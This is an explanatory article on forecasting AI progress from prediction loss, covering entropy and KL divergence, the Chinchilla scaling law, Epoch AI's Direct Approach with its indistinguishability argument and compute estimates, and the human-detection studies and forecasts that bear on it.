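# Forecasting AI progress from prediction loss, scaling laws and capability data

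## Entropy, prediction loss and scaling laws

Quantitative forecasting of AI progress uses measurements to estimate how fast AI systems will improve and when they will reach a given level of ability. The measurements include how well a model predicts text, how much computation and data were used to train it, and how it scores on tests. The best-known method based on text prediction is the Direct Approach, which the research group Epoch AI proposed in 2023. In late 2026, the leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic published records of how their models' text prediction had improved over the years, OpenAI in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

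Many of these forecasts estimate when transformative AI will arrive. The term comes from the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it roughly as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed version of the definition includes AI that could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a change. It also includes AI that could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, at a similar cost to human workers, and cases where AI-centred surveillance or weapons themselves drive the change. Because the definition is based on effects, a system could be transformative while lacking many human abilities. Readers tend to underrate the scale of such a change. *What Open Philanthropy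 Means by "Transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser) charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the shift after the industrial revolution is much larger than those around the Black Death and the two world wars.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how a model learns to predict well. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, start out random. The training program runs the model over real text, checks what probability it gave to each token that came next, and adjusts the parameters to make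 the real text more probable.

Surprise (also called "surprisal") measures a single prediction as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A token with probability 1 has zero surprise. Base-2 logarithms give surprise in bits, so a token with probability one half has a surprise of 1 bit. Natural logarithms give it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the surprise of the text is the sum of their surprises.

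Suppose that only three words can follow "the cat slept on the", and that in real text they do so with the probabilities p below. A model instead predicts the probabilities q.

| Next word | True probability p | Predicted probability q | Surprise for a perfect predictor | Surprise for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 bit (0.69 nats) | 2 bits (1.39 nats) |
| floor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 bits (1.39 nats) | 2 bits (1.39 nats) |
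| roof | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 bits (1.39 nats) | 1 bit (0.69 nats) |
| Average, weighted by p | | | 1.50 bits (1.04 nats) | 1.75 bits (1.21 nats) |

The perfect predictor's average, 1.50 bits, is the entropy of the next word, H(p) = −Σ p log p. Some surprise remains even for a predictor that knows the true probabilities, because the text itself could have gone several ways. The model's average, 1.75 bits, is its cross-entropy loss, H(p, q) = −Σ p log q, or simply its loss. The gap of 0.25 bits (0.17 nats) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q). It is the extra surprise that comes from predicting with the wrong probabilities. In general,

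loss = entropy + KL divergence.

The identity follows from splitting log(1/q) into log(1/p) + log(p/q) and averaging over p. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p, so the loss cannot fall below the entropy. Entropy depends only on the text, so better models can reduce the loss only by reducing the KL divergence.

Nobody knows the true distribution p for real language. Researchers can still estimate a model's loss by averaging its surprisal over a large amount of text it was not trained on, because this requires only the model's probabilities and the actual tokens. However, they cannot tell from this measurement how much of the loss is entropy and how much is KL divergence.

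Perplexity expresses the loss on another scale. It is e raised to the loss in nats, or 2 raised to the loss in bits. One can think of it as the number of equally likely options that would produce the same average surprise. In the example, the perfect predictor has a perplexity of 2.83 and the model has one of 3.36. Giving all three words a probability of one third would score 3, so the model does worse than uniform guessing, because it put its highest probability on the wrong word. Perplexity and loss always rise and fall together, and Pachocki treats them as equivalent. "Log-perplexity", a common term in research papers, is another name for the loss.

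### Why a better predictor is a better compressor

The bits in the table are also bits in the computing sense. Someone storing a long series of these words can give the most common word the shortest code, using 0 for "mat", 10 for "floor" and 11 for "roof". This averages 1.5 bits a word, which equals the entropy. Someone who relied on the model's probabilities would give the one-digit code to "roof" and two-digit codes to the others, and would need an average of 1.75 bits a word. For a thousand words, the two files would take about 1,500 and 1,750 bits, and the difference is 1,000 times the KL divergence. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can average fewer bits a word than the entropy.

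Real probabilities are rarely exact halves or quarters. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how arithmetic coding handles this. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the actual token's part, divides that in the same way for the next token, and so on. It then stores a binary number that identifies the final interval. Well-predicted text leaves a wide interval, which a short number can identify. The number's length is within a couple of bits of the text's total surprise. A reader with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text exactly. Training a model to lower its loss is therefore the same as training it to compress.

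Language models compress text much better than conventional programs do. Delétang and colleagues compressed a billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 32.3% of their original size with the standard program gzip, and to 8.9% with Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Models often train on Wikipedia, though, so part of that result may come from memorization. Greene avoided this problem by testing models on news articles from 2026, published about a year after the models' release. Gzip reduced the articles from 8 bits per byte to 3.03, and the newer program zstd reduced them to 2.47. Three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters, reduced them to 0.80, 0.66 and 0.60.

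These figures leave out the size of the model, which is also needed to decompress the text. With the model included, Greene's smallest model would need about 4,800 bits per byte on the one-megabyte news sample, and would compress better than zstd only on collections larger than about 2.9 gigabytes. Language models are therefore impractical for storing small files, but the compression rate without the model's size is still the relevant measure of prediction.

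Greene's results also show how much the loss depends on the text. On James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, the largest of the three models had a loss of 1.87 bits per byte, three times its loss on news. Some of that gap may come from the book's higher entropy and some from worse prediction. Loss per token also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Two models with the same total loss on a sentence can have different losses per token because they split it into different numbers of tokens. Measuring loss in bits per byte removes that difference.

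### The scaling law

Loss became useful for forecasting when researchers found that it falls in a regular way as models grow. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that fall. The one that the Direct Approach uses comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens, and fitted their final losses with

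L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with the loss in nats per token.

E is the irreducible loss, which remains when both N and D go to infinity. Hoffmann and colleagues say that it should correspond to the entropy of natural text. The second term, A/N^α, is the loss added by the model's limited size, since even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. The third, B/D^β, is the loss added by limited training, since the model takes a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. In the identity above, E represents the entropy and the other two terms represent the KL divergence.

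That reading needs care, because E is an extrapolation and nobody has observed a model with a loss near it. Liu (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, describes the floor as containing *at least* the entropy, so E may be larger than the entropy. The constants are also less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula and put E at about 1.82. The form of the law has lasted better than the constants, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still describes the Hoffmann approach as widely used.

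Training cost enters through compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A good approximation is

C ≈ 6ND.

The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this rule with a detailed count for models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the two agreed to within 10%.

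A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. The compute-optimal model is the one with the lowest loss for that amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and trained on more than four times as much text. The published formula gives the following results for the two models.

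| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute, 6ND | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Penalty for size, A/N^α | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for training, B/D^β | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss (with E = 1.69) | 1.99 | 1.94 |

(Chinchilla's terms do not quite add up because of rounding.) Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text, and a larger network could have done little to reduce that part. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model with 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split by three methods and found each time that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has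 since become the usual rule of thumb for reaching the lowest loss with a given amount of training compute. Developers often have other aims, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many models are trained on far more text than the rule suggests because a small model is cheaper to run.

The same formula gives the effect of compute on loss. If N and D are chosen optimally for each amount of compute, the avoidable loss (the part above E) falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or about C^(−0.15) with the published exponents. Ten times the compute removes about 30% of the avoidable loss, and halving it takes roughly 90 times the compute. Liu derives a value of one third for both α and β from how the network and the training process work. With those values, the avoidable loss falls as C^(−1/6), and halving it takes 64 times the compute. In both cases returns diminish steeply, but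 the formula has no point at which more compute stops reducing the loss.

### From loss to ability

All of this concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Developers then apply post-training to the resulting base model, chiefly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task. According to Kaplan, post-training teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants, among other things. Pachocki thinks these later methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining. If that is right, pretraining loss tracks the foundation of what an AI system can do. Two products built on the same base model have the same pretraining loss, but they can still differ a great deal in what they accomplish.

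Even for base models, the formula doesn't show how loss translates into ability. It predicts that Chinchilla's loss is about 0.06 nats per token lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 academic subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Nobody could have worked out those scores from the two losses. Liu says that low loss is necessary for good performance but may not be sufficient, and suggests that of two models with equal loss, a wide one may be better at recalling knowledge and a deep one at reasoning.

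*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), which set out the reasoning behind the Direct Approach, describes a problem that every forecast from prediction loss has to solve. A scaling law gives the compute needed to reach a given loss, but it predicts only the loss. To forecast a date for transformative AI, a forecaster also needs to know what loss would be low enough, which requires some account of what a system with that loss can do.

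## The Direct Approach: how much compute until an expert cannot tell the difference

Barnett and Besiroglu choose the target loss by asking how much of a model's output an expert must read to recognize that a machine wrote it. If the expert would need more text than a piece of work contains, they treat the model as capable of doing that work. Statistical theory relates this reading length to the KL divergence, which the scaling law relates to compute.

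### Indistinguishability and competence

The argument assumes that if a model's work cannot be distinguished from human work, the model is competent at that work. Suppose a language model writes long, new software projects that match human projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in every relevant respect, including whether the code compiles into a working program. Such a model can program, at least in a functional sense, because otherwise its projects would contain faults that a careful examiner could use to identify them. Alan Turing's 1950 Imitation Game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, relies on the same idea.

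A program can match people's results without closely imitating them. For example, it can play Go very well and still be easy to recognize from its moves. Close imitation may therefore be much harder than matching results, and developers may find a way to automate the same work with less compute. For this reason, Barnett and Besiroglu present their figure as an upper bound on the compute needed. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later web page that uses the method to forecast dates, describes the bound as "soft" and as unlikely to exceed the true requirement by more than a few orders of magnitude, as long as models of the current general type remain dominant.

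Perfect imitation would take infinite compute, because under the scaling law no model reaches the irreducible loss. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore defined a measure of good-enough imitation, called k-performance. It is the average number of samples a judge needs to reliably tell the model's behaviour from that of a human expert at the same task. A sample is one move in chess, or one token in text. There is no limit on how strong the judge can be, and it can have special tools or unlimited time.

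Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program with a k-performance of 250 relative to a grandmaster. The grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell the program from a human grandmaster, and most games end well before that. The program will therefore usually pass for a grandmaster in a single game, and they expect it to play about as well as one, or better.

The example also shows that passing for an expert over a given length rules out only the faults that tend to show up within that length. A program that played like a grandmaster except for one losing blunder every 250 moves would also have a k-performance of about 250. If it made 40 moves in a typical game, it would lose roughly one game in six to these blunders.

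### How an ideal judge decides

To calculate k-performance, Barnett and Besiroglu begin with an ideal judge, who knows exactly how probable any text is if a human wrote it and if the model wrote it. The judge uses the sequential test that Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed for deciding between two hypotheses when evidence arrives piece by piece. Starting from even odds, the judge works as follows:

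1. Read the next token and take the logarithm of its probability under the model divided by its probability under human writing. This log-likelihood ratio is positive if the token is more typical of the model.
2. Add it to a running total. By Bayes' rule, the total is the logarithm of the odds that the model wrote the text.
3. Stop when the odds reach 9 to 1 in either direction, which is 90% confidence. The total is then +ln 9 or −ln 9, about 2.20 nats either way.

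How fast the total changes depends on who wrote the text. With each token, it rises on average by D(model‖human), the KL divergence averaged over the model's text, if the model wrote it, and falls on average by D(human‖model), the KL divergence averaged over human text, if a human did.

A judge who stops at 90% confidence is right nine times out of ten. When the model is the true author, the average total at the stopping point is therefore 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, which equals 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76 nats. Wald proved that the average total at stopping equals the average number of steps times the average size of a step. It follows that

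average reading length ≈ 1.76 / (KL divergence per token).

At 0.01 nats per token, the ideal judge reads about 176 tokens. Raising the required confidence to 99% increases the evidence needed to 0.98 × ln 99, or 4.50 nats, and the reading length to about 450 tokens. No sequential rule with error rates as low as the judge's needs a smaller sample on average, according to a theorem by Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz given in lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science.

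The formula assumes that the total lands almost exactly on the threshold when the judge stops. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, pointed out that this fails for a model whose output is nearly always convincing but has an occasional obvious tell, like the badly drawn hands in some AI images, because one tell can raise the judge's confidence far past 90%. Sempere did not expect this to cause much error, though it matters more when the KL divergence comes mostly from rare mistakes.

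The derivation so far also treats each sample as an independent draw, but each token in a text depends on what came before. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore model language as a process that is stationary, meaning its statistics don't change over time, and ergodic, meaning one long enough sample reveals all of them. For such a process, the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem guarantees that a predictor's average surprise per token converges to its cross-entropy loss as the text gets longer. The judge's running total is a difference between two such surprises, so over a long text it also grows at a steady average rate, and the same formula applies.

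Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that real language is neither stationary nor ergodic, because a word can depend on other words arbitrarily far back. Sempere doubted whether the assumption covers texts that report new scientific discoveries. Length is another difficulty, because the theorem describes what happens as a text grows without limit, but the ideal judge in the central case below reads only about 400 tokens. Early tokens have little context before them, so they may well carry a different amount of evidence from later ones.

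### The slowdown factor

People need more text than an ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu model this by dividing each piece of evidence by a slowdown factor before adding it to the judge's log-odds. With a slowdown factor of 50, a judge would need 50 times as much text, or about 8,800 tokens at 0.01 nats per token.

Barnett and Besiroglu also describe a judge who weighs evidence correctly but notices only part of it. A judge who notices 2% of the evidence again needs 50 times as much text, and they treat this judge as interchangeable with one who notices everything but gives it one-fiftieth of its proper weight. The two need nearly the same amount of text but differ greatly in accuracy. A judge who underweights the evidence has seen about 110 nats of it by the time they feel 90% sure, and will almost never be wrong. If forced to guess early, this judge would do as well as an ideal one, because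 dividing the total by 50 does not change which answer it favors. A judge who misses 98% of the evidence is wrong one time in ten at 90% confidence and guesses badly on short texts.

Sempere objected that a judge who was merely slow could notice this and correct for it. He suspected that people also misread evidence, taking some signs of a machine for signs of a human.

The slowdown factor also weakens the opening premise. If an expert needs 21,000 tokens to identify the model and is 53 times slower than an ideal judge, the ideal judge would need only about 400. The expert therefore misses a detectable difference between the model's writing and human writing. The difference might be harmless, such as a slight overuse of common words, or it might be a subtle error in a proof. Indistinguishability guarantees competence only when the judge can catch every fault that affects the work. A higher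 slowdown factor makes that less likely and also lowers the compute requirement.

### From reading length to compute

The scaling law supplies the KL divergence if one takes the irreducible loss E to be the entropy of text. What remains is the avoidable loss, A/N^α + B/D^β. For a given amount of compute C, Hoffmann and colleagues derived the best model size and training length as

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

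Their published constants make G about 1.34. Substituting N and D into the scaling law then gives

avoidable loss ≈ 814 × (C/6)^(−0.154) nats per token.

Reading length is inversely proportional to the avoidable loss, so it grows as compute to the power 0.154. A developer needs about 3 million (10^6.5) times as much compute to make a model's output pass for ten times as long.

By this formula, an ideal judge would recognize Chinchilla after 7 tokens, given its avoidable loss of about 0.25 nats. A judge 50 times slower would need about 360 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

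Barnett and Besiroglu had no measurements for the slowdown factor or for the length of text that transformative AI would have to sustain, so they asked their colleagues at Epoch for estimates and averaged them. The resulting 15th to 85th percentile ranges were 9.85 to 289 for the slowdown and 3,129 to 141,714 tokens for the length. Epoch AI later explained that it used the scientific paper as the reference point for the length, because AI that can produce research indistinguishable from human research would probably be transformative. It estimated that the average paper is 5,600 tokens long.

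The geometric centres of the two ranges are a slowdown of about 53 and a length of about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four average papers. An ideal judge would have to read 21,000/53, or about 395 tokens. That requires a KL divergence of 1.76/395, or 0.0045 nats per token. Solving the formula for C gives about 1.1 × 10^35 FLOP, roughly 190 billion times the compute that trained Chinchilla. The best model for that budget would have 4 × 10^15 parameters and train on nearly 5 × 10^18 tokens. These figures assume the training methods of 2022.

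The table shows how the requirement changes with the two estimated inputs.

| Required length (tokens) | Slowdown factor | Tokens an ideal judge reads | KL divergence allowed (nats per token) | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21,000 | 53 | 395 | 0.0045 | 1.1 × 10^35 |
| 3,129 | 53 | 59 | 0.030 | 4.5 × 10^29 |
| 5,600 (one paper) | 53 | 105 | 0.017 | 2.0 × 10^31 |
| 141,714 | 53 | 2,660 | 0.0007 | 2.7 × 10^40 |
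| 21,000 | 289 | 73 | 0.024 | 1.8 × 10^30 |
| 21,000 | 9.85 | 2,140 | 0.0008 | 6.7 × 10^39 |
| 21,000 | 1 (ideal judge) | 21,000 | 0.00008 | 2.0 × 10^46 |

The last row gives the bound if experts were as fast as an ideal judge. It is eleven orders of magnitude above the central figure, so 10^35 looks attainable mostly because of the guess that experts are about 53 times slower.

Two errors in the published formulas have little effect. Barnett and Besiroglu print G without its exponent, which changes the answer by less than 1%. Epoch AI's later page gives A as 306 instead of Hoffmann and colleagues' 406.4, and using the lower value would cut the central requirement to about 5 × 10^34 FLOP.

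The exponents matter far more, because a small error in an exponent becomes very large over so long an extrapolation. Epoch AI gives α and β a standard deviation of 0.05 each. If both are higher by that amount and the other constants stay the same, the central requirement falls to around 10^30 FLOP. If both are lower, it rises to around 10^42. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because refitting the law with different exponents would also change A and B.

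Epoch AI's interactive model also lowers the compute requirement, because the method gives an upper bound. It multiplies the requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, which reduces 10^35 FLOP to about 10^32.

### Whether the irreducible loss is the entropy

In the central case, the model's loss has to be within 0.0045 nats of the entropy of text, but the scaling law gives only how far the loss is from E. The calculation therefore works only if E and the entropy differ by less than 0.0045 nats.

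Nobody knows E that precisely. The published value is rounded to two decimal places, so it could be off by up to 0.005 in either direction, and the refitted value differs from it by almost thirty times the target.

Liu's point that the floor contains *at least* the entropy means that some of E could be a permanent shortcoming of this type of model, for example because it can only take a limited amount of earlier text into account. If that part were just 0.01 nats, the KL divergence would stay above 0.01 however large the model grew. A judge slowed 53-fold would then recognize its output after about 9,400 tokens at most, so no amount of compute would reach the required 21,000, and the upper bound for this type of model would be infinite.

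There is also some evidence that the slope of the scaling law changes as compute grows. Hoffmann and colleagues plotted the lowest loss reached at each level of compute and fitted straight lines, on logarithmic axes, to the first, middle and last third of the points. The lines had different slopes, so a projection from small models differs from one based on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues left this curvature for later work. The Direct Approach extends their scaling law to eleven orders of magnitude more compute than Chinchilla used.

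### Which divergence the loss measures

A model's loss is measured on human text, so it includes D(human‖model), the rate at which a judge reading human text gathers evidence that a human wrote it. Barnett and Besiroglu define k-performance using samples from the model, and a judge reading those gathers evidence at the rate D(model‖human). Their derivation has a formula for each case, but the scaling law gives only D(human‖model), and they use that divergence in both formulas.

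If the model's probabilities are all slightly wrong, by a few per cent each, the two divergences are almost equal and substituting one for the other makes almost no difference. They can differ greatly when the errors are rare and large. Suppose that people use a certain kind of expression for one token in a hundred, and that the model gives it a probability of one in a billion but is otherwise perfect. D(human‖model) is then 0.15 nats per token, and from the loss one would expect an ideal judge to identify the model within about 12 tokens. But the judge reads the model's own text, where the only evidence is the expression's absence. That gives 0.01 nats per token, so the judge has to read more than 200 tokens.

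Suppose instead that one in every hundred tokens the model writes is an expression that people almost never use. This raises its loss on human text by only 0.01 nats per token, which suggests a reading length of about 175 tokens. But a single appearance of the expression is enough to identify the model, so an ideal judge stops after about 90 tokens on average. A reading length estimated from the loss can therefore be too short or too long.

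Some older experiments found errors that hardly show up in the loss. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reports that long texts generated by models that did well on the usual next-token tests became much less predictable as they went on, while human text did not. Researchers measure loss by having the model predict each next token of a human-written text, but a model generating its own text has to continue from its earlier mistakes, which can build up. For models like these, the loss would make a long generated text seem harder to detect than it is.

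Developers also rarely sample from a model's raw probabilities. A common method, top-k sampling, allows only the k most probable tokens at each step, such as the top 40. Human writers often choose a token outside the top 40, so the restricted sampler gives zero probability to most long human texts, and D(human‖sampler) is infinite. D(sampler‖human) remains finite, and the underlying model's loss doesn't change. A scaling law for pretraining loss applies to unrestricted samples from a base model, which people seldom read.

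### Testing human judges

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would read text written by a human or a model, pressing a key to reveal each word, and signal when they were 90% sure which it was. They would have plenty of practice, and rewards for speed and calibration would encourage them to be right about 90% of the time when they signaled. The slowdown factor is the average amount they read divided by the amount an ideal judge would need. Repeating the experiment with different models would test whether the factor is constant, as Barnett and Besiroglu predicted. The volunteers' accuracy would also help show whether people underweight evidence or miss it, because a judge who only underweighted it would be right far more than 90% of the time.

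Barnett and Besiroglu say that the ideal judge's performance can be calculated from the KL divergence, but nobody knows the KL divergence of a real model. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes the same obstacle for its ideal measure of text quality, which would require the best possible discriminator between human and model text. Using E as a substitute for the entropy leaves a wide margin of error. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 is 0.25 above the original E, which means an ideal judge would need 7 tokens, but only 0.12 above the refitted E, which means it would need 15. The choice of E therefore changes the measured slowdown by a factor of two and the compute requirement by a factor of about 90.

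Nobody appears to have published results from the experiment. Epoch AI called the slowdown perhaps the most subjective of its parameters, because it lacked reliable data on how fast trained judges can tell real text from generated text. In a 2024 explanation of the method, Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, still described the experiment as a potential one.

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) had already run a similar experiment in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*. They showed raters 16 tokens of text and asked whether a person or a machine had written it, then kept doubling the length, up to a maximum of 192 tokens, and asked again each time. The machine text came from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Paid online workers did no better than chance. University students who had first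 gone through ten examples as a group reached 71.4% accuracy at the full length, and the best of them reached 85% or more.

Ippolito and colleagues also trained a classifier based on the language model BERT to do the same task. They compared three ways of sampling text from GPT-2: top-k, unrestricted sampling, and nucleus sampling, which leaves out the least probable tokens at each step. The table gives accuracy at 192 tokens. The last column is an estimate of how many times more evidence the classifier extracted than the students did, assuming the total evidence in a passage is normally distributed.

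| Sampling method | Classifier accuracy | Student accuracy | Evidence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k (k = 40) | 88% | 64% | 11 |
| Nucleus (p = 0.96) | 81% | 77% | 1.4 |
| Unrestricted | 79% | 71% | 2.1 |

These ratios are rough, because the students saw only 50 machine-written passages for each method and the classifier is weaker than an ideal judge. Even so, switching from nucleus to top-k sampling made the text easier for the classifier to detect and harder for the students, which a constant slowdown factor cannot explain. Ippolito and colleagues think that people notice errors of meaning, while classifiers detect statistical oddities such as the overuse of common words. If improving models stop making errors of meaning before they lose these oddities, the slowdown factor will rise with model quality. An expert could then fail to distinguish a model's text from a human's at a higher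 loss than the Direct Approach assumes.

In a larger experiment, *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) analysed 21,646 rounds of an online game introduced in *RoFT* (2020). Players saw a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time and had to say when a machine had taken over from the human author. They chose the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, against 10% by chance. Players who received a detailed guide and earned course credit according to their scores improved with practice, while players with neither did not. In rounds where the passage switched to an unrelated news article, players averaged only 2.75 points out of 5, compared with 2.08 over all rounds, so many missed even an abrupt change of subject. A measured slowdown factor would include this kind of inattention as well as the limits of expert perception.

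Some results don't fit a slowdown factor of any size. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, about 80 participants identified the model's news articles, each roughly 500 words long, with 52% accuracy. Under the scaling law, an ideal judge would have needed about six tokens to tell the difference. People who merely underweighted the evidence would have guessed correctly almost every time after 500 words, so these readers must have missed nearly all of it or misread much of what they noticed. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave people transcripts of Turing tests, in which an interrogator had questioned either a person or an AI system, and the readers were right less often than chance. Slowness or inattention could not push accuracy below chance, but mistaking signs of a machine for signs of a person could, as Sempere suspected.

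Experience also makes a large difference. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer hired annotators to label 300 non-fiction articles as written by people or by commercial models such as GPT-4o and o1-pro. For each human article, they had a model write a counterpart with the same title and intended length. Annotators who often used language models for writing were very good at telling the two kinds apart, without special training or feedback. These models were much more capable than GPT-3, yet five years earlier almost nobody could reliably tell GPT-3's articles from human ones. The articles in this study were longer, and the models had gone through post-training, which probably gives them a recognizable style that pretraining loss does not measure. Readers had also had years to learn that style. The amount of text an expert needs to tell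 the difference can therefore fall while models improve, and a slowdown factor measured with one group of judges may not hold for the next.

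## What the Direct Approach forecast, and the objections to it

The Direct Approach yields a compute requirement, such as the central estimate of 10^35 FLOP. To turn this into a date, Epoch AI's interactive model projects how much compute developers will have each year and finds when that amount passes the requirement. In the version last updated in March 2024, the median year for transformative AI was 2029, with a probability of 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100.

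### From a compute requirement to a date

The compute requirement is expressed as a probability distribution because nobody knows the slowdown factor or the length of text that transformative work needs. Epoch's staff supplied ranges of 9.85 to 289 for the slowdown factor and 3,129 to 141,714 tokens for the length. Barnett and Besiroglu fitted a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) to each range. A program draws a value from each distribution, calculates the compute required, and repeats this many times.

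Some of the estimated compute requirements fall below 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time, which had not produced transformative AI. An early version of the calculation implied about a 12% chance that transformative AI already existed. Deleting every result below 10^25 would have left a sudden jump in probability at that point. It would also have kept requirements just above 10^25, which most people would doubt too.

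Barnett and Besiroglu knew of no principled way to make the correction, so they treated transformative AI as an event that could happen at any time, at a rate that rises with the size of training runs. In Epoch AI's version, the rate is proportional to compute to the power 0.3 and reaches one arrival per year when training runs match the requirement. The history consists of eight years of runs at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25. The chance of getting through that history without transformative AI would be 22% if the requirement were 10^25 FLOP, 82% if it were 10^28 and almost 100% if it were 10^35. Bayes' rule scales down the probability of each requirement accordingly, so low requirements lose most of their probability.

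Three projections determine how much effective compute developers will have:

- **Spending.** The largest training run of 2023 cost an estimated $61 million. Epoch AI expected this to grow by between 146% and 246% a year, and to level off at between 0.0137% and 1.46% of gross world product. The middle of that range was about $165 billion in 2023.
- **Hardware.** A dollar bought about 4 × 10^17 operations in 2023. The projection extends the trend in the speed of the best chips and adds up to a 250-fold gain from specializing them for AI.
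- **Algorithms.** Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. Epoch AI started from an estimate for computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and adjusted it with a staff poll on how far progress in potentially transformative models would differ.

The ranges for spending are 80% confidence intervals. The model multiplies the three quantities and counts transformative AI as achieved once the product exceeds the requirement. The table shows a simplified version that uses one middle value for each input and assumes chip speed grows by 30% a year before specialization.

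| Input | Level in 2023 | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $61 million | ×3.0 | 0.47 |
| Operations per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | ×1.6 | 0.21 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | ×1.8 | 0.27 |
| Effective compute | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | ×9 | 0.95 |

At this pace, effective compute passes 10^32 FLOP, the central requirement after Epoch AI's downward adjustment, in about 2030, close to the model's median. The training run that passes it would cost around $100 billion. Nearly half of the yearly growth comes from spending, which can't keep tripling for long after that, so a requirement not met by the early 2030s may not be met until much later. This helps explain why the distribution is so lopsided, with a 10th percentile of 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084.

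### Which inputs move the date most

Earlier versions of the model gave later dates. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reported a median of 2036 for the August 2023 version, with a 70% probability by 2050. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its range for yearly growth in spending from 34–91% to 146–246% when it switched from the trend for the very largest training runs to the trend for all significant ones. With the older growth rate, the simplified calculation above gives 2033 instead of 2030. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (May 2024) also gives a median of 2033, so it may have used settings from before the change.

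Hadshar also tested the model with inputs from a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks and related trends, including spending and algorithmic progress. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to grow by only 6.4–11% a year, and algorithmic efficiency by 0.09–0.2 orders of magnitude a year. Their inputs moved the model's median from 2036 to 2065, and the experts' inputs moved it to 2052. Growth in spending made the largest difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress, while the current level of spending hardly mattered.

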